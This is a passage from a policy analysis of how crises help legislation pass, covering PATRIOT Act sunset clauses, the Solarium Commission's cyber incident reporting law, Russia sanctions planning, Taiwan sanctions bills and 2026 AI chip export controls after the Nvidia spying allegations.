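The speed at which these laws passed is weaker evidence that preparation helps, because frightened legislators can move quickly without an old plan. On 14 September 2001 Congress authorised the president to use military force against those responsible for the attacks, using a text officials had written in the previous three days. The memo had nothing to do with the House changing its vote on the bank rescue, which followed a fall in share prices.

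Neither department controlled the final text, and the people who draft a law have even less control over how officials later use it. Jim Sensenbrenner, the Republican who introduced the PATRIOT Act in the House, protested in 2013 that the government had used one of its provisions in ways the act did not allow.

### The case against laws passed in fear

Critics of emergency laws argue that frightened legislators grant too much power and that governments rarely give it back. The best-known example is the one Sensenbrenner complained about, Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation, with the approval of the secret intelligence court. An earlier law had covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms. From May 2006 the court accepted the government's argument that records of who called whom and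 when, for almost everyone in the country, were relevant because analysts might need to search them. The public learned of this in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency. A federal privacy board reviewed the programme the next year and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States.

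Two other powers grew in ways that few people had discussed in October 2001. The PATRIOT Act made it easier for the FBI to issue national security letters, which demand phone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. Requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to more than 47,000 in 2005, and in 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had often misused the letters and had undercounted them. The Act also allowed delayed-notice searches, a power that Congress had removed from a drug bill in 2000, and investigators used them mainly against drug crime. In the 2013 fiscal year, the federal courts counted 11,129 requests for such searches or for extensions, of which 51 concerned terrorism.

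Supporters of the act answer that most of it was overdue. An article in National Review challenged critics to name a provision that made sense only as a reaction to a crisis, and argued that police and courts should be able to rely on a law remaining in force. That argument is fair for roving wiretaps, which criminal investigators had used for years. It is less convincing for section 215, because many legislators who voted to keep it did not know how the government was using it.

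### How well the sunset clauses worked

A sunset clause is supposed to reduce the damage from an emergency law by forcing legislators to review it once they are calmer. The PATRIOT Act's record on this is mixed, although Human Rights First's *Myth v. Fact* (2022) claims that Congress refined the act's temporary powers at each expiry date.

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| End of 2005 | Extended the date twice, then made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent in March 2006 and renewed sections 206 and 215 until the end of 2009 |
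| End of 2009 | Renewed both sections for two months, then for a year |
| February 2011 | Renewed them for three months, then for four years |
| June 2015 | Let them lapse briefly, then banned the bulk collection of phone records and renewed them until December 2019 |
| December 2019 | Extended them to March 2020, then let them lapse |

By April 2003, Senator Orrin Hatch and other Republicans already wanted to make the temporary powers permanent (Walker 2003, *Sunrise, Sunset*). By the first deadline, the government had used the powers for four years, but legislators had little information about the results. According to *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society*, the administration predicted disaster if it lost any power but supplied almost none of the details needed to judge the powers. Two months after Congress renewed them, the secret court approved the bulk collection of phone records.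 Congress later put two of the short extensions, in 2009 and 2019, inside large spending bills, which left little room for a separate debate.

The 2015 deadline had more effect. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* credits it with forcing Congress to settle the dispute over phone records by passing the USA FREEDOM Act, two years after Snowden's leaks. Without a deadline, the article argues, the phone records programme might have continued while the dispute dragged on. That seems plausible, but the deadline was not the only cause. Snowden had told the public what the government was doing, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not permit it. At the two previous deadlines, when the programme was still secret, Congress had renewed section 215 without limiting it.

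A more serious criticism, made in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013), is that sunset clauses reassure worried legislators, who then vote for a harsher law than they would otherwise accept, and that the promised correction does not come. The claim about correction fits 2006 and 2011 well, but 2015 and 2020 less well. The 2001 votes only partly support the claim about reassurance. The Senate passed a version with no sunset clause by 96 to 1, so few senators needed the reassurance. It may have mattered more in the House, where Armey and the Judiciary Committee had both demanded an expiry date.

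Leaving out a sunset clause can be worse. The 2001 authorisation to use military force had no expiry date, and later presidents relied on it for operations against groups that did not exist at the time of the September 11 attacks. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that a sunset clause would almost certainly have narrowed the authorisation over time. That confidence is hard to justify, given how often Congress renewed parts of the PATRIOT Act with few changes, but an expiry date would at least have required Congress to vote on renewal.

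Independent review made some of these deadlines more useful. In December 2005, senators from both parties blocked the renewal on the day the New York Times revealed that the government had been wiretapping people in the United States without warrants. The final bill, of March 2006, ordered the inspector general to audit both section 215 and the national security letters, and the audit found that the letters had been misused. The power to issue them had no expiry date, but the temporary provisions had given critics a chance to demand scrutiny of it.

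Another answer to the objection is to write emergency laws before there is an emergency. Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt (2018), who were senior government lawyers during the financial crisis, argue in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* that new tools usually arrive too late when Congress creates them during a crisis. Until October 2008, the government could help a failing financial firm that was not a bank only through a secured emergency loan from the Federal Reserve. But drafting early does not guarantee moderation. The internet surveillance proposal of 2000 had a more protective alternative, also written in calm conditions, but Congress enacted the weaker protections in 2001. Officials may also use powers very soon after requesting them as a precaution. In July 2008 Paulson asked for authority to support the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, reasoning that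 it would calm investors and make a bailout unnecessary. Congress agreed on 30 July, and the government took control of both companies on 7 September.

The bank rescue also had a sunset clause, which worked as intended and ended the Treasury's authority to make new commitments under TARP in October 2010. In a 2010 law on financial regulation, Congress also removed some of the powers officials had relied on during the crisis, including the Federal Reserve's ability to lend to a single failing firm. Alvarez and colleagues regret this, because the next crisis may require those powers.

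Ending TARP was easier than ending a surveillance power. The panic had visibly passed, banks were repaying the money, and auditors published what the Treasury had spent. The programme was also deeply unpopular, so few politicians wanted to defend an extension. By contrast, nobody could show that the threat of terrorism was over, and most of the evidence about surveillance was secret. Anyone drafting a sunset clause for an AI bill would have to consider whether the law's situation would be more like TARP's or the surveillance powers' when the clause took effect.

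## SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline: a cyber reporting law prepared by a commission

The Treasury and the Justice Department prepared their proposals inside the executive branch. For cyberattacks, Congress instead set up a commission in 2018 to recommend laws before a major attack happened. The commission recommended, among other things, that companies running critical infrastructure, such as pipelines and power grids, should have to tell the government when hackers break in. Congress passed such a law in March 2022, after two serious attacks, a failed attempt to use the annual defence bill, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By November 2026, the law had still not required any company to report.

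### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the defence act for the 2019 fiscal year, naming it after Project Solarium, a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had teams argue for rival strategies towards the Soviet Union. Four of the 14 commissioners were serving members of Congress: Senators Angus King and Ben Sasse, and Representatives Mike Gallagher and Jim Langevin. King and Gallagher were the co-chairmen. The other commissioners were outside experts and senior officials, including the director of the FBI and the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). According to Mayer Brown's *Virtual Town Hall* (2020), the commission held more than 300 interviews and tested its ideas in a tabletop exercise and with red teams, whose job was to attack them.

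The commission's March 2020 report made 82 recommendations, and its staff were already turning many of them into bills. Baksh (2020) reported that February, in *Coming Cyber Commission Report Loaded with 75 Ways to Improve Security*, that the executive director, Mark Montgomery, wanted the four legislators to be able to take finished text to their own committees. The staff released all 54 drafts in July as the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Legislative Proposals* (2020). Montgomery's covering letter explains that the commissioners had neither edited nor approved the drafts, and that the staff expected to refine the wording with congressional committees.

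Several of these proposals became law without a shock. The defence act for 2021 created the post of national cyber director. It also gave new powers to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps companies and other agencies defend their networks. Congress passed the act on 11 December 2020, two days before the public learned of the SolarWinds intrusion. A bill already advancing through Congress and sponsors on the relevant committees were enough to pass these measures. The act did not include mandatory incident reporting.

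### Two attacks and a missed defence bill

SolarWinds makes software that organisations use to manage their networks. Hackers hid malicious code in its updates, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The hackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then broke into at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The government learned of this because FireEye, a security firm that was itself a victim, chose to disclose the attack, although no general federal law required it to.

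On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline found ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, on its business computers. The company shut down its pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The pipeline stayed closed for five days, and petrol stations ran out of fuel. Colonial paid the criminals about $4.4 million. It told the FBI about the attack, but CISA's acting director testified that the company had not contacted his agency.

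Congress now had a prominent problem and a draft bill, but its committees wanted their own versions. A Senate bill of July 2021 gave companies 24 hours to report, which business groups considered far too short. In August the House Homeland Security Committee circulated a draft that proposed a new office within CISA to review the reports. The House included its version in the defence bill it passed in September.

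Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, objected that the duty covered too many businesses. The Hill's *Lawmakers mull way forward on cyber after its cut from defense bill* cites a report that he asked the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, to block it. According to The Record, negotiators agreed on the night of 6 December to make the change Scott wanted, which CISA supported. House leaders released the final defence bill the next day without the provision. An aide to the House Armed Services Committee told Federal News Network that the text had come in too late.

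Bennie Thompson and Yvette Clarke, the two House Democrats who had led the effort, had hoped to send the measure to the president by the first anniversary of the discovery of the SolarWinds hack. CyberScoop's *Cyber incident reporting mandates suffer another congressional setback* reported that they blamed Senate Republican leaders for delaying until "the window closed", meaning the deadline for the defence bill. The public was still concerned about cyberattacks, and most of the people involved still wanted a law.

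Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and on 1 March the Senate unanimously passed a package of cyber bills that included incident reporting. Fear of Russian cyberattacks had given the proposal more momentum, according to AMWA, an association of large water utilities. The Justice Department and the FBI then objected because companies would report to CISA and not to the FBI, even though the FBI's director had sat on the commission. According to Holland & Knight's *Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements for Critical Infrastructure Sectors Signed into Law* (2022), Congress moved the text into a large spending bill, which President Biden signed on 15 March.

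The law came 15 months after SolarWinds, ten months after Colonial Pipeline and 19 days after the invasion. gabsherm's account links it to SolarWinds alone, but the dates suggest that the war mattered more in the final weeks. It is hard to say how much more, because negotiators had settled the dispute with Scott in December and the measure might have passed in the next large bill even without a war.

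### The draft and the act compared

The staff's four-page draft reporting bill had two sections numbered 3 and some cross-references to subsections that did not exist. The table compares the draft with the enacted text in the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022).

| Subject | Commission staff's draft, 2020 | Act, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Critical infrastructure companies that meet the homeland security secretary's criteria, once the department has notified them | Organisations in critical infrastructure sectors that fit a definition in CISA's rule |
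| Deadline | 72 hours after learning that an incident may have happened | 72 hours after reasonably believing that one has happened; CISA may not demand a report sooner |
| Ransom payments | No separate duty | 24 hours after paying, even if the attack falls below the reporting threshold |
| Which incidents | Loss of sensitive information, disruption of business, or a suspected attack by a state | "Substantial" incidents, including serious disruption and break-ins through a supplier or cloud provider |
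| Reports to other agencies | Do not count | Can replace a report to CISA if the content and timing are similar and the agencies have an agreement |
| Enforcement | None | A request for information, then a subpoena, then a civil action; state and local governments are exempt |
| Start | No date, and no deadline for the criteria | Dates in CISA's final rule |

The criteria for choosing who must report are better evidence of the draft's influence on the act than the 72-hour period in both texts, because European data protection law and US defence contracts already used that period. Under the draft, the secretary was to consider how likely a company was to be a target, and the consequences of an attack for "national security, economic security, or public health and safety". The act includes both criteria in nearly the same words. It also kept CISA as the recipient of the reports.

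The main additions were a duty to report ransom payments, in response to Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and references to suppliers, in response to SolarWinds in 2020. Companies got a later start to the 72-hour reporting period and credit for reports they already make elsewhere. The act also protects them from some legal liability for what they report (R Street Institute, 2022). In return, CISA gained the power to demand information from companies that do not report.

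gabsherm writes that the act drew heavily on the commission's 80-plus recommendations. That is too broad, since the act mainly carries out one of them, number 5.2.2. The commission supplied the basic design, and committee staff and industry then spent a year changing how it worked. Its draft gave Congress something to start from, but did not save it from having to negotiate the parts that people disagreed about.

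### A law waiting for its rule

The act left the most contentious question, which organisations would have to report, to a later CISA regulation. None of the reporting duties apply until that rule takes effect. Congress gave the agency two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finalise it.

CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024, a few weeks late. The agency estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 entities in 16 sectors (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). Businesses complained that it was too broad, cost too much and overlapped with other reporting requirements, and some legislators agreed. Jen Easterly, the departing head of CISA, warned in January 2025 that conflicting deadlines and definitions could become a "recipe for dysfunction" (Ma and Montgomery, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, 2025).

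CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and set itself a target of May 2026. It postponed public meetings planned for that spring when the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed. More than 1,200 people took part when CISA held the meetings in June, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA then missed a September target. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still under way on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Biden signed the act. Until then, reporting to CISA remains voluntary for most companies, as it was before SolarWinds.

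Part of the delay comes from how Congress reached agreement. It passed the act without settling which businesses were covered and left that definition to CISA. Scott had objected in 2021 that the duty covered too many businesses, and businesses made the same objection to the proposed rule in 2024, when the policy window had closed and there was less pressure to settle the question. CISA also lost nearly a third of its staff in 2025, which probably added to the delay.

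The commission's draft would have had the same problem, because it also depended on criteria that the department had yet to write, and it set no deadline for them. Its one advantage was that each company's duty began when the department notified it, so officials could have started with a short list of the most important operators. A stronger bill might have named a first group of operators itself, or imposed a simple reporting duty that took effect on a fixed date if the department's rule was late.

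### The pipeline directives

The TSA, best known for screening airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Before the Colonial shutdown it had relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. On 27 May 2021, 20 days after the shutdown began, it announced a binding directive to the operators of about 100 critical pipelines. From the next day they had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and have a cybersecurity coordinator available at all times. They also had 30 days to compare their defences with the TSA's guidelines and report any gaps. A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware.

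The TSA could act this quickly because of a power Congress gave it in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks. If the head of the agency decides that transport security requires immediate action, the agency can issue a directive without first asking for public comment. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it. Congress wrote this power mainly with aviation in mind, but 20 years later the TSA used it to respond to an attack on a fuel company's computers. David Pekoske, who led the TSA in 2021, had been one of the Solarium commissioners, so he already knew the case for mandatory reporting.

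Skipping public comment caused problems. Pipeline companies said the July directive was too rigid and that some of its requirements did not suit pipeline control equipment. In 2022 the TSA extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours and rewrote the July directive to specify results instead of methods. The directives also expire after about a year, so the agency has had to keep renewing them. It proposed a permanent regulation in November 2024.

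An agency can use this route only where it already has authority. The TSA extended reporting to railways in December 2021, the same month Congress dropped the reporting law from the defence bill, but it could not require reports from hospitals or banks. The Environmental Protection Agency tried something similar for water systems in March 2023 by reinterpreting an existing inspection requirement. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the policy, a federal appeals court suspended it, and the agency withdrew it in October. Anyone drafting an AI incident reporting bill might therefore first check which agencies can already demand such reports, and from whom.

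### What the commission counts as implemented

The commission closed as a government body in late 2021 and continued as a non-profit, which publishes an annual count of how many of the commission's recommendations the government has carried out. Montgomery, who ran the original staff, co-writes the count, so it is partly a self-assessment. A recommendation counts as implemented once Congress has passed a law containing it, the president has issued an executive order, or someone has taken "other definitive action". Ma and Montgomery therefore list the incident reporting law as fully implemented, although its duties are not in force.

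gabsherm's figure of roughly 80 per cent implemented probably comes from the previous year's edition. Ma and Montgomery (2024), in *2024 Annual Report on Implementation*, put about 80 per cent of the original 82 recommendations in two categories combined, "fully implemented" and "nearing implementation". Only 48 per cent were fully implemented. In 2025 that share fell to 35 per cent, or from 39 recommendations to 29, the first substantial reversal since the counts began. The authors blame budget and staff cuts, lapsed programmes and changes of leadership. In August 2025, for example, the director of national intelligence announced the closure of a centre for cyber threat intelligence that the commission had wanted Congress to strengthen.

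The written definition does not explain all of these downgrades, since a law has still been passed even if the programme it created loses its funding. The authors evidently consider later performance for some recommendations, but not for incident reporting. Fewer than 29 recommendations are both in force and working, though their report does not give enough detail to calculate the number.

Their lowest category is for recommendations that face serious obstacles but are "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action". In 2025, only two of the original 82 recommendations were in it. The project keeps model bills for some of its unadopted recommendations on its website, where congressional staff can find them.

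## War and espionage: sanctions on Russia, plans for Taiwan and controls on AI chips

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, which helped the incident reporting law pass Congress, surprised much of Europe, but the White House had been planning for it since November 2021. By the time it began, American officials had drafted sanctions and agreed most of the trade restrictions with their allies. Some members of Congress want to prepare in the same way for a Chinese attack on Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In late 2026, Congress came close to passing tougher controls on those chips after a spying allegation, without a war.

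### The Tiger Team

The Biden administration had planned badly for its withdrawal from Kabul in August 2021, and its staff wanted to avoid a repeat. According to *War in Ukraine* (Hoffman, 2025), a review of three books on the conflict, they proposed a "tiger team" from several departments to work full time on a possible Russian invasion. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, approved the idea and chose Alex Bick, the National Security Council's director for strategic planning, to lead the team. HotAir's *Inside the White House preparations for a Russian invasion* (2022), an extract from a Washington Post report, lists the departments of Defense, State, Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security as members, along with the US aid agency in case of a humanitarian crisis.

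Intelligence officers outlined what Russia might do, from a limited assault on part of Ukraine to a full invasion that replaced President Zelensky's government and occupied most or all of the country. An official told the Post that the team prepared for each of several plausible scenarios instead of trying to guess which one would happen.

Nakashima and Parker (2022) reported in the Post that the team had run two tabletop exercises, each several hours long, and that Cabinet officials took part in one. The team also wrote a playbook of possible responses for the first two weeks of an invasion. According to Political Wire's *White House Prepares Possible Response to Russia* (2022), which quotes the same story, officials said the work had led them to take some steps before any invasion began.

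Bick later assessed the team in a book chapter. Hoffman quotes him as saying that the team developed ideas that "otherwise would have languished" while agency heads dealt with more immediate demands. Bick was judging his own project, though Hoffman also credits him with honesty about its failures of imagination.

### What was ready on the first day

American officials spent hundreds of hours over five months working on the sanctions on Russia, according to Wadhams (2022), in *Many of Biden's own aides didn't think his Russia sanctions plan would work*. Before the invasion, Peter Harrell, who worked on international economics at the National Security Council, told a conference that the government had fully drafted its measures and could publish them almost immediately. The government did not need a new law, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president freeze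 foreign assets after declaring a national emergency, and the Commerce Department could already restrict exports. Senators tried to write their own sanctions bill that winter but gave up in mid-February because they could not agree on whether to impose some of the penalties before an invasion.

Allied governments took more persuading. Boak (2022), in *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine*, describes meetings in Brussels, Paris, London and Berlin that often lasted six hours. European companies stood to lose several billion dollars a year in sales to Russia. When the talks stalled, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called her counterparts and warned that they would not want to be holding out once people were dying. Every government involved agreed to the export controls before the invasion.

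Raimondo thought the threat of an imminent attack produced the agreement. The warning therefore had some of the effect of a shock before the attack came. The United States had helped make the warning believable by publishing intelligence about Russia's preparations. *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine* (Gurantz, 2024) argues that these disclosures, together with diplomacy and military restraint, helped win allied support, but accepts that their effect is hard to measure.

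The first sanctions did not follow the plan exactly. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2022), an official had promised in January to "start at the top of the escalation ladder and stay there". But Russia began with a smaller step on 21 February, when Vladimir Putin recognised two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine and ordered troops into them. President Biden responded by imposing penalties on two banks, some people close to Putin and sales of Russian government debt. The next day he added the company behind a new gas pipeline to Germany. Wadhams reports that this first package underwhelmed financial markets.

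Russia launched its full invasion on 24 February, and the United States announced the heavier measures the same day. It restricted Russia's two largest banks and cut off exports of semiconductors, computers, telecommunications equipment, lasers and sensors.

Governments agreed on other important measures only after the fighting started:

- **Russia's central bank.** Within days the allies blocked the bank's foreign assets, which made about half of its reserves of more than $600 billion unusable. Boak's sources said that Washington had deliberately kept this option from its allies beforehand, in case Russia moved the money. Daleep Singh, the White House's top international economic adviser, already thought Biden's threat of severe sanctions could mean nothing less, according to CNAS's *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025).
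- **The SWIFT payment messaging system.** The administration had avoided this before the war because of the damage it could do to European economies. On 26 February the allies agreed to remove several Russian banks from the system.
- **Putin himself.** Officials had discussed sanctions on him but had not adopted them. They did so on 25 February.
- **Oil.** Biden banned imports of Russian oil on 8 March, although he had been trying to keep petrol prices down.

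American officials had thought of most of these measures in advance but left them out of the agreed package because they seemed too costly or provocative, or because they depended on surprise. Within two weeks, those objections mattered much less. Someone preparing for a policy window might therefore draft a few options that look politically impossible, as well as those that colleagues already accept.

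### What the planners got wrong

The scenarios were right about the attack but wrong about how the armies would perform. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* calls the experts' judgements of Russian and Ukrainian military strength "wildly at variance with reality". Many Western analysts had expected Kyiv to fall within days. In the most severe scenario in the Post's account, Russia would take over the country. Russia attempted this but failed to capture the capital and became stuck in a war that lasted years.

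A two-week playbook was of limited use in such a war, so the planners had to start again. By late March, a White House Tiger Team was meeting three times a week to consider what to do if Russia used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, attacked supply convoys on NATO territory, or extended the war to Moldova or Georgia (The Japan Times, 2022).

Other governments received the same warnings but did not believe that Putin would do something so damaging to Russia. Sullivan said in a Taipei Times retrospective (2026) that the United States had shown them overwhelming evidence. The article's lesson is that officials should not dismiss a scenario just because it seems irrational.

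The threat of sanctions also failed to prevent the war. More than a dozen current and former officials told Wadhams that they had doubted it would change Putin's behaviour. One senior official replied that a more basic aim was to show Putin that the West would oppose him together, and the sanctions were more successful at that. They did less economic damage than some supporters first claimed. In March 2022 a vice president of the European Commission said that Russia's financial markets were close to collapse, but the Russian economy shrank by less than 3 per cent that year and grew the next. Drafting the sanctions early had made the response faster and more united, but not strong enough to stop Russia.

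### How an attack on Taiwan would affect AI

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors. It has started production in Arizona, but most of its advanced manufacturing is still in Taiwan, along with most of the specialised packaging that joins a processor to its memory.

A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip production without damaging a factory. Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates much of its electricity. The factories also need a steady supply of foreign chemicals and spare parts. An invasion could destroy the plants or scatter the engineers who run them. Even if China captured the plants intact, it would struggle to keep them running without maintenance from suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch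 company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

Existing data centres would keep running, because AI chips last for several years, but the stoppage would limit new data centres and the training of larger models. Chip prices would rise, and governments might have to decide whether the remaining chips went to the armed forces, AI developers or other industries. China would suffer too, but it makes some AI chips and already has limited access to Taiwan's best ones, so a long stoppage could narrow the American lead.

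It is unclear which AI laws a crisis over Taiwan would favour. Support for subsidies and tighter export controls would probably grow, since each remaining chip would be worth more. Rules that slow down American developers might become harder to pass, because opponents would say they were too risky during a confrontation with China.

### Sanctions bills that wait for an attack

In April 2023, members of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party took part in a tabletop exercise about an invasion of Taiwan. They concluded that sanctions would do little to stop a war once it had begun. Economic threats could deter China only if the United States made them early and unambiguously, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *The STAND with Taiwan Act* (2024).

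The bill in that title is an attempt to make such a threat. Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator from Alaska, introduced the first version in 2022. It would have required "comprehensive and devastating" sanctions if China's People's Liberation Army invaded Taiwan, according to his office's *Sullivan Introduces STAND with Taiwan Act* (2022). Mike Gallagher, who had co-chaired the Solarium commission, planned to introduce a matching bill in the House.

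Sullivan tried again in March 2023. That version's official title, reproduced in AGORA's *STAND with Taiwan Act* (2023), sets the condition as "if the People's Liberation Army initiates a military invasion of Taiwan". The Lobby News' *STAND with Taiwan Act of 2023* (2023) explains that either the president had to determine that China or one of its proxies had started an invasion, or Congress had to enact a joint resolution making that determination. The president would then have to freeze the property of senior Chinese officials and bar them from the United States, and the Treasury would have to act against specified financial institutions.

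This trigger had two weaknesses. China could blockade the island, or seize a small outlying one, and leave room for argument about whether an invasion had begun. A president who did not want to impose the sanctions could also decline to make the determination. Congress could not easily overrule the president, because a joint resolution needs the president's signature or, after a veto, a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

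The latest version, which Sullivan introduced on 11 March 2026, deals with the first weakness. According to a summary by congress.wiki (2026), it covers blockades and other hostile acts as well as invasion, and applies when China is carrying out such acts or is about to. The president would have to make regular findings on whether either is the case. Many of the sanctions would follow within three days of a finding that met the bill's conditions, according to PolicyRisk's *STAND with Taiwan Act of 2026* (2026). However, the wider trigger depends more on judgement, because it is harder to establish that a government is planning a blockade than that troops have landed. A mistaken finding could make a crisis worse.

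None of the versions has become law. The 2024 bill, which the Democratic senator Tammy Duckworth co-sponsored, did not get past the Senate Banking Committee, according to LegiScan's *STAND with Taiwan Act of 2024* (2024). The 2026 bill has not advanced since it was introduced either. It will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and Sullivan or another member would then have to reintroduce it.

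A president could impose many of these sanctions without the bill, using the same 1977 law that Biden used against Russia. The bill would add an obligation to act quickly and a public warning to Beijing. But a bill that lists its targets also gives China years to move its money. Washington kept its plan for Russia's central bank secret to prevent Russia from doing this. Congress also cannot compel allies to join the sanctions. Persuading European governments to give up part of their trade with Russia took months, and China's economy is roughly nine times as large as Russia's.

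### The Nvidia allegations

The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since August 2022. Smugglers responded by relabelling shipments or sending them through other countries, and Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres abroad. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

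On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. It also reported that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer, and American authorities already suspected it of diverting chips to China. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, by Swan, Haberman and colleagues, relies on anonymous people briefed on classified surveillance, so outsiders cannot check the central claim. Nvidia said Jensen Huang's contacts with her were normal and that customers like Megaspeed received no sensitive information. The Chinese embassy called the allegations smears. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target of a spy plot*, American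 officials do not believe Jensen Huang knew of any intelligence work.

He acknowledged a personal relationship with her on 8 November and resigned four days later. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump and Vice President Vance lobbied the directors. They think his return gave the campaign for tighter chip controls more momentum.

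The affair also drew attention to sales the government had allowed. Records released on 19 November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since stopped sending its H200 chips, the most advanced it could sell to China.

The Commerce Department could act without Congress. On 16 November it issued an interim rule on the rental of restricted chips through overseas data centres, and a week later it added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its trade blacklist. Permanent limits on what the administration could approve would require an act of Congress.

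### Chip bills for the year-end defence act

The annual defence bill was the obvious place to put restrictions on chips. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two. The House version had no comparable restrictions on chips, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). After the scandal, the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding some.

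Legislators chose three bills that predate the October report, then changed parts of their text. The table follows the accounts of Kasanmascheff, Lau and colleagues, and Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*.

| Bill | Before the scandal | Version for the defence bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licences; passed a House committee 42 to 2 in January 2026 | Bans sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and limits remote access to advanced chips |
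| Chip Security Act | Introduced in 2025 to stop chips being diverted | Requires a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Would have stopped firms such as ASML servicing some machines already in China | Lets them service restricted machines with American permission; also restricts sales of chipmaking tools |

Eastland's sources said the bills had changed very little. That seems inconsistent with the history of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which began as a way for Congress to review individual licences and became a ban. Accounts also differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe a draft circulating in November that would have made it permanent.

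Two of the three prepared bills relate to the scandal. Tracking would address the suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips, and limits on remote access would cover the rental of chips in places such as Johor. The third, the MATCH Act, concerns Dutch and Japanese machine makers that had no part in the affair, but its supporters had it ready when Congress turned to China and chips, much as the Justice Department had its surveillance proposals ready in 2001. The original report said that Jensen Huang had received no warning that a foreign intelligence service might be targeting him, but none of the bills, as Eastland describes them, deals with how the government should warn executives in that position.

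On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill, giving the sponsors the last approval they needed from congressional leaders and committee chairmen. A fourth measure, the BLADE Act, had circulated in November, but Eastland does not list it. In early December, negotiators still had to publish the final defence bill, both chambers had to pass it and Trump had to sign it before the three bills could become law. Eastland notes that administrations usually lobby for last changes at this stage. Trump has said repeatedly that China should not have Blackwell chips, which makes a veto over that provision less likely.

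A similar attempt had failed a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it from the 2025 defence bill. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him.

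The comparison is unusually close, because the kind of vehicle and the main opponent were the same in both years, and it suggests that the scandal mattered. But an election came between the two attempts. On 3 November, five days after the first report about Alice Huang, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The House committee's vote in January also shows that the AI OVERWATCH Act had strong support from both parties before either event. The election may have made the deadline less important to the bills' supporters than it was to those of the cyber reporting law in 2021. Elizabeth Warren, a senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, backs all three bills, and her party will control the committees from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

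### The objections to the chip provisions

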